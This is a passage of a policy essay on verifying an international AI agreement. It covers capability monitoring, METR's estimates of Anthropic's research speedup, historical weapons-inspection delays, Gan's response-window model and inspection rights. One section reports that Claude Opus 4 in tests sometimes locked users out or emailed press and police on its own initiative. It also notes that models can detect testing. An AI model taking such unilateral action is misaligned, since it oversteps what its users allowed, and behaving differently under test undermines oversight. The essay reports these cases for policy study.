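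Governments could instead prevent developers from making models that can do AI research. One proposal would limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. This might have worked before 2025, but models that can lead research projects now exist, and Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing one. A state with a copy would need only unmonitored chips to run it.

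### Capability gains that nobody can explain

If an agreement froze both computing and research, models should stop improving. Continued improvement would suggest a violation somewhere, much as the missing growth medium did in Iraq. Inspectors could check for this by testing models regularly, even if they knew little about how developers had improved the models.

A gain in capability would be harder to interpret than 17 missing tons. Researchers cannot yet predict well how capable a model will be from the computing and data used to train it, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Progress also changes pace for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason step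 by step. A secret project could also never submit its model for testing.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how uncertain such measurements are even with the developer's help. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's estimate of the speedup still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

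METR and Anthropic also described similar evidence differently. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

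Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. Inspectors working under managed access would need the same right, and a government guarding a military project would probably redact more.

### Whether an agent would refuse or report

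An agent might refuse to do forbidden research, or might report it, and there is some evidence that models can act this way. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 would sometimes lock users out of their systems or email the press and law enforcement when it found serious wrongdoing in tests and had instructions to act boldly. But the tests concerned obvious wrongdoing, whereas AI research is ordinary work that companies build their models to do, and Claude leads a quarter of it at Anthropic.

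A verifier could not rely on AI agents to refuse forbidden research or report it. Scher wrote in June 2026 that training models to refuse AI research still faced serious robustness problems, and a state that has a model's weights can retrain it. The state can also give an agent a cover story, as Biopreparat did with its employees. Many of those employees guessed the truth from their surroundings, but an agent sees only what its operator shows it, which may be one harmless-looking part of the project. Even an agent that tried to report the work would need a connection to the outside.

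If a report did get out, inspectors would have trouble judging it. Pasechnik's and Alibek's accounts strengthened each other because the two men had held different jobs. Two copies of an agent with the same records would not provide independent evidence, and anyone with a language model could write a convincing false report. Inspectors would have to treat the report as a tip and look for chips, purchases or people that confirmed it.

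### AI as an inspector's tool

Inspectors could also use AI to quickly translate and index an archive the size of the one UNSCOM received at the Haidar farm, then list every place where a date, quantity or serial number conflicted with a state's declaration. This might have helped with a discrepancy like the one in the Air Force paper on chemical bombs, but only after Iraq had handed the paper over. Inspectors would still need to check the important findings themselves.

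AI may also help with interviews. Mulligan cites a system that used facial movements and gaze to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to be less accurate in the field. Even at 98 percent, it would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 honest researchers, so inspectors could use the result only to decide whom to question further.

A state could also use AI to deceive inspectors. Iraq's forged papers about growth medium failed partly because they conflicted with suppliers' records and with the way hospitals buy it. AI could produce thousands of pages of emails, laboratory notes and purchase orders that agree with each other. Inspectors would then have to rely more on records the state did not control, such as suppliers' accounts, and on tamper-evident logs whose hashes they had received before the state knew what it would need to explain.

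## Choosing inspection rights and judging whether discovery comes in time

Every method of checking data centers and research agents would miss some violations. Before joining an AI agreement, a government would have to judge whether the methods and inspection rights together would expose a violation in time for other states to respond. The four historical cases give some idea of how long discovery takes.

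### How long discovery took

In the table below, a suspicion counts as serious once someone outside the program had specific evidence. Confirmation is harder to date, because intelligence agencies may be sure of something years before inspectors or the state confirms it publicly. Where these dates differ, the table gives a range. Iraq has two rows because inspectors exposed its enrichment program much faster than its biological one.

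| Program | Work began | First serious suspicion | Confirmed | Start to confirmation | First source | What proved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | 1973 | 1980 to 1989 | 1989 to 1992 | 16 to 19 years | Informants on the Sverdlovsk outbreak, then Pasechnik | Pasechnik's testimony, site visits and Yeltsin's admission |
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1980s | June 1991 | July 1991 | Up to 11 years | Satellite images and a human source | Photographs of the calutrons and Iraq's admission |
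| Iraq, biological weapons | 1988 or earlier | 1991 to early 1995 | July 1995 | At least 6.5 years | Foreign suppliers' records | Imports of growth medium and Iraq's admission |
| Syria, al-Kibar | About 2001 | 2005 to spring 2007 | Spring 2007 to May 2011 | 6 to 10 years | Foreign intelligence | Photographs of the reactor, then the IAEA's analysis |
| Iran, Fordow | 2002 to 2007 | 2006 to 2008 | September 2009 | 2 to 7 years | Satellite images, then probably a human source | Iran's letter, then an inspection |

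Much of the delay came after the first suspicion. Twelve years passed between the informants' reports on Sverdlovsk and Yeltsin's admission, and up to six between the first clues about al-Kibar and the IAEA's finding. Confirming Iraq's calutrons took only weeks, because inspectors were already in the country and could go to the places their source identified.

The length of the delay matters less than how close the state had come to its goal. Syria had not loaded fuel into its reactor, and Iran had no centrifuges at Fordow, so each state was probably at least a year from having material for a bomb. Discovery of the biological programs gave no such warning time, because the Soviet Union had stockpiled weapons long before Pasechnik defected and Iraq had filled its bombs and warheads before UNSCOM existed.

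Nuclear programs are slower because a state has to finish a large plant before it can make anything useful. AI would resemble the nuclear cases while a state was building a big data center. Once the chips were running, it would resemble the biological cases, because a large cluster could reach the draft agreement's training limit within days.

### Programs that nobody found

The table includes only discovered programs, so it probably makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose ten states started hidden programs in 2000, and outsiders found six of them after an average of eight years. That average leaves out the other four, which have stayed hidden for 26 years so far. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many undiscovered programs there are.

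The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) shows how this problem can mislead. It concludes that American intelligence learned of foreign nuclear weapons efforts fairly early "in every known case". But its cases include neither al-Kibar, which Syria was already building in 2005, nor Fordow, where Iran may have begun work in 2002. The study also counts Iraq as a success because American suspicions went back to the late 1970s, although analysts did not recognize Iraq's main enrichment method until 1991.

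Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, compared Cold War intelligence estimates from several countries and reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programs were right well over 90 percent of the time. When agencies were wrong, they usually underestimated a program. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, so the memorable error of 2003 was unusual. This research faces the same selection problem, because researchers can count an estimate as wrong only after the truth comes out.

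Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear programs remain secret. States usually want rivals to know about their weapons, for deterrence and prestige, and new governments often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason may not apply to AI, because a state could gain more from using a secretly trained model quietly than from announcing it.

Baker also compares the records of different verification systems. Ordinary safeguards agreements failed to reveal secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The negotiators of these agreements seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report such sites. The agreements worked well at declared facilities, where no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb. The stronger systems that followed, including the Additional Protocol and the later US-Russian missile treaties,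 have no known major failures.

That record is encouraging but thin. Baker calls the Protocol "nearly untested" against secret facilities, because no state is known to have tried building one while applying it. The Protocol may have deterred states from trying, or they may not have wanted to cheat. It did help in Iran, where inspectors used it to take samples at three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all three. But it does not let inspectors reach certainty quickly. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force.

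### Comparing the delays with the pace of AI

Delays like these would be much too long for AI at its present pace. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Even two years, the shortest possible delay in the table, is more than three times that lead. If a country's computing capacity doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years.

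Inspection procedures for AI would also become outdated quickly. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 paper from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, draws on the centre's database of arms control agreements. In it, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. They expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months.

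However, an effective agreement would itself slow progress, so today's pace is not quite the right comparison. The size of the slowdown would depend on what the agreement restricted. If it restricted research and froze the number of chips, as well as capping training runs, a cheat would have little outside progress to copy and a roughly fixed amount of hardware. Inspectors would then have more time, though nobody can say how much.

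### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which computing capacity keeps growing. Two countries stop improving their AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must detect this and restart its own program before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available to the leader the response window.

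The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's published or leaked work. At first, learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress, but there is less left to learn as the gap closes. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

Meanwhile, computing capacity doubles every six months, even while both countries obey the agreement. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause therefore has 16 times as much capacity as one that cheats from the start. It catches up sooner, which leaves the leader less time to respond, even though the gap in capability has not changed.

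Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. In the main example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheat that other states catch in time ends up in the open race. If *q* is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth:

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q = 3.2 − 2.2q

This falls to 2.5, the value of cooperating, when *q* is about 32 percent. Detections come at random, at an average of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is about 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

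Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and cooperation gives each country only 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than racing. Neither will accept a loss larger than that gain, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. The shortest window that works is then 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Longest average wait for a detection that still deters | Cost of monitoring | Worth paying? |
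|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries no longer gain enough from cooperating to justify the monitoring. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so it remains worthwhile until month 25.5.

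These dates depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never worthwhile |

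Gan's values are illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. In the model, being overtaken temporarily also counts as a decisive loss. Yet in the main example, a leader that never responded would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, after the scheduled end of the pause.

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but 68 percent of secret breakouts would still succeed. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require 2.3 ÷ 12 = 0.19 detections a month even at the start. This would cost 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to either country.

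Even the weaker standard is demanding compared with past cases. An average wait of 31 months is within the range for Fordow, but 15 months is shorter than any total delay the historical cases clearly support.

The most useful result, which does not depend on the exact numbers, is that an agreement can become unsafe without anybody breaking it if chips keep accumulating during a pause. In Gan's model the window shrinks only because computing grows, so a verified freeze on chip production would stop it from shrinking. This is a good argument for limiting chips as well as training.

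### What inspectors may demand

Faster discovery depends partly on how soon inspectors can get into a suspicious place. Existing agreements differ a good deal:

| Arrangement | Where inspectors may go | Notice | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Anywhere | None | Nobody legally, though Iraq often did |
| Additional Protocol | Anywhere, but at undeclared places they begin with environmental samples | Usually 24 hours | A host that cannot give access may offer a nearby place |
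| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any facility | 12 hours | The host cannot, but enough other members can |
| Nuclear test ban treaty (not in force) | The area of a suspected test | Set by the treaty | At least 30 of 51 council members must approve |
| Draft AI agreement, challenge inspection | A suspected site | 24 hours | Any member of a council that includes the United States and China |

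UNSCOM had the broadest rights and still needed four years to expose Iraq's biological program, so access alone is not enough. The Additional Protocol is a more realistic model because well over a hundred states have accepted it voluntarily. But its rule for undeclared places would need to change so that AI inspectors could look inside immediately rather than take swabs first, since chips leave no traces for swabs to pick up.

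The Chemical Weapons Convention grants the strongest formal inspection rights of any treaty that states joined freely, but no state has ever used its challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states are reluctant to accuse a violator backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should automatically trigger an inspection under an AI agreement, so that no government has to make an accusation.

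Automatic triggers would solve that problem, but sensors raise false alarms, and each false alarm would send inspectors to somebody's data center. Fixed quotas avoid both problems. According to Baker, the US-Russian missile treaties allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year, and neither side had to explain why it chose a site. But these inspections covered only declared sites, so an AI agreement would have to extend the quotas to undeclared ones.

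*Trust but Quantify*, the other Uppsala analysis, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification terms of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including the depth of access and whether inspections begin automatically. START I, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, has the highest score, 58.7, and the Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but there are many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues find are better explained by politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict terms of the other, while countries negotiating treaties with many members usually settled for weaker ones.

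The score rates only a treaty's text, so a high score doesn't show that the treaty works in practice. New START, the last of the US-Russian treaties, scores 56.8, but Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

Who carries out inspections also depends on how many members a treaty has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that under two-party treaties, states inspect each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with many members use inspectors from an international organization about half the time. These organizations also rely far more on remote monitoring than states do, which would suit data centers. Hiring inspectors would be harder, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000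 to $3 million.

### Transparency and security

Governments have a reason to resist inspection even if they intend to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the other side could exploit the information in a war or an arms race. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

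How badly the requirements conflict depends on what else inspectors would see. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships, which spies and reporters could count from outside the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because this would have required inspections. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons Britain had and that France would then stop relying on British protection.

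Coe and Vaynman also apply the argument to Iraq. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and almost every obstructed inspection involved a site connected with his security. They conclude that without this conflict Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and that there would have been no war in 2003.

The conflict was real, but that conclusion goes too far. Iraq's other reasons for obstruction, such as fear of punishment for past crimes, would have remained.

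The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The two sides settled on narrower access. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left through the gate. They could use a sensor to determine whether a missile was a banned type without learning the design of a permitted one.

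Large commercial data centers are a little like the warships, since outsiders can already see many of these centers and most hold few military secrets. A data center at an intelligence agency is much more like Saddam's palaces. Equipment that reports only whether a declared job passed a check would serve the same purpose as the sensor at Votkinsk. A state could also keep its most sensitive work in a few small buildings with limited computing, so that inspectors would need less information from those sites.

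Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a trusted third party that would see everything and report only whether the state was complying. But that trust is hard to keep. UNSCOM was supposed to be a neutral body, and the United States used it as cover for eavesdropping.

### Using intelligence without exposing its source

Governments hesitate to share tips with inspectors because the details may reveal to the suspected state which official talked or which telephone is bugged. But other states have little reason to believe an accusation without evidence, especially since the United States wrongly claimed in 2003 that Iraq had active weapons programs.

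The National Academies propose using a tip to find evidence that anyone can see. Suppose an informant reports a hidden cluster in a particular warehouse. The intelligence agency gives inspectors only the address. The inspectors then buy a thermal image, look up electricity records and ask suppliers about cooling equipment. If this evidence supports the tip, the inspection request can cite it without mentioning the informant. If that is not enough, the accusing government can brief a few other members privately.

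The timing of a visit can still expose a source, so inspectors might visit the warehouse along with several others chosen at random. They should also check that their evidence is independent. If the same agent gave them the supplier's name, the supplier's records might be genuine, but inspectors would be looking only where the agent had pointed. Inspectors should accept tips from governments but share nothing in return, because passing their notes to another government would give the host a good reason to refuse access.

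The IAEA compares what states declare with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news reports and tips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reports that the agency keeps declarations confidential and draws conclusions about each country roughly once a year. An AI inspectorate could copy this method but would need to reach conclusions much faster, because two years into Gan's pause, a yearly review could easily come after the follower had caught up.

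### From an anomaly to a finding

Baker describes how nuclear inspectors begin with cheap checks that produce many false alarms, then use expensive checks only on the cases that remain. They normally ask the state to explain an anomaly before they demand more access. An AI inspectorate could follow a similar sequence, requiring stronger evidence before each more expensive step.

| Step | Evidence | Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
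|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A record or sensor reading that does not fit | Secure the data and ask for an explanation within days | A few hours of staff time | The violation continues and no further check begins |
| Open question | An explanation that fails a check | Rerun jobs, count chips and ask suppliers for records | Interrupted work and some loss of commercial secrecy | Weeks lost, during which the operator can delete evidence |
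| Suspicion | Independent evidence about a particular place or project | Inspect at short notice under managed access | Exposed secrets and a host less willing to cooperate | The host moves the equipment |
| Provisional finding | A violation is more likely than an innocent explanation | Switch off the chips involved while the host replies | Lost computing and a diplomatic dispute | The violator may reach its goal |
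| Finding | Several kinds of evidence, and a reply that does not explain them | Report to all members, who may impose sanctions or end the pause | A working agreement collapses, or states go to war | The violator keeps its advantage and others stop trusting inspectors |

Suppose one site in 1,000 is in violation, and a check catches 90 percent of violations but wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant sites. Checking all 1,000 sites will wrongly flag about ten, so a flagged site has only an 8 percent chance of being in violation. If a second check of the same quality, with unrelated errors, also flags the site, that chance rises to 89 percent. But requiring both checks to flag a site lowers the probability of catching a violation from 90 to 81 percent. Each additional check required would further reduce false accusations but miss more violations.

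The right standard of evidence depends on these costs. If acting against an innocent state costs *F*, and failing to act against a guilty one costs *M*, acting makes sense when the probability of guilt is above:

F ÷ (F + M)

In an example with invented numbers, if asking a question does 1 unit of harm and might expose a violation that does 99, it is worth asking when the probability of a violation is 1 percent. Ending the agreement might do 90 units of harm if the state is innocent, while waiting another month does 10 if it is guilty. Members should then wait until they are 90 percent sure of guilt before ending the agreement. If the response window has almost closed, waiting another month could do 90 units of harm, and members would need to be only 50 percent sure. This is dangerous because they would be under pressure to act on weak evidence when an error would destroy the agreement. The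 best way to avoid this situation is to find violations early.

A refusal to admit inspectors needs a separate rule. The National Academies expect other countries to treat a refusal as an admission of guilt if the case for inspection is serious. Iraq shows why that inference is unsafe. A better rule would treat the refusal as a violation of the access rules and require the host to keep the site's chips switched off until inspectors enter. Other states would get some protection without having to decide what was inside.

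Inspectors must also be able to close a case without proving innocence. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and in 1993 invited the IAEA to check. The government handed over production records and let inspectors go anywhere relevant and interview former staff. Even so, the agency could account for the country's highly enriched uranium only to within about 25 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. It reported that it had no evidence of anything missing, which is about as strong a conclusion as any inspectorate can support.

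The whole sequence has to fit inside the response window. In Syria, the IAEA took almost three years after visiting al-Kibar to reach its finding, but the leader in Gan's example has less than six months by the second year. Withdrawal rules could use up most of that time. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because that is how long the fastest large data center took to build. If members also had to give this notice after a finding, they would have less than two months to detect the violation and complete every other step. An agreement should let them resume development as soon as inspectors report a serious violation, and keep the notice period for other withdrawals.
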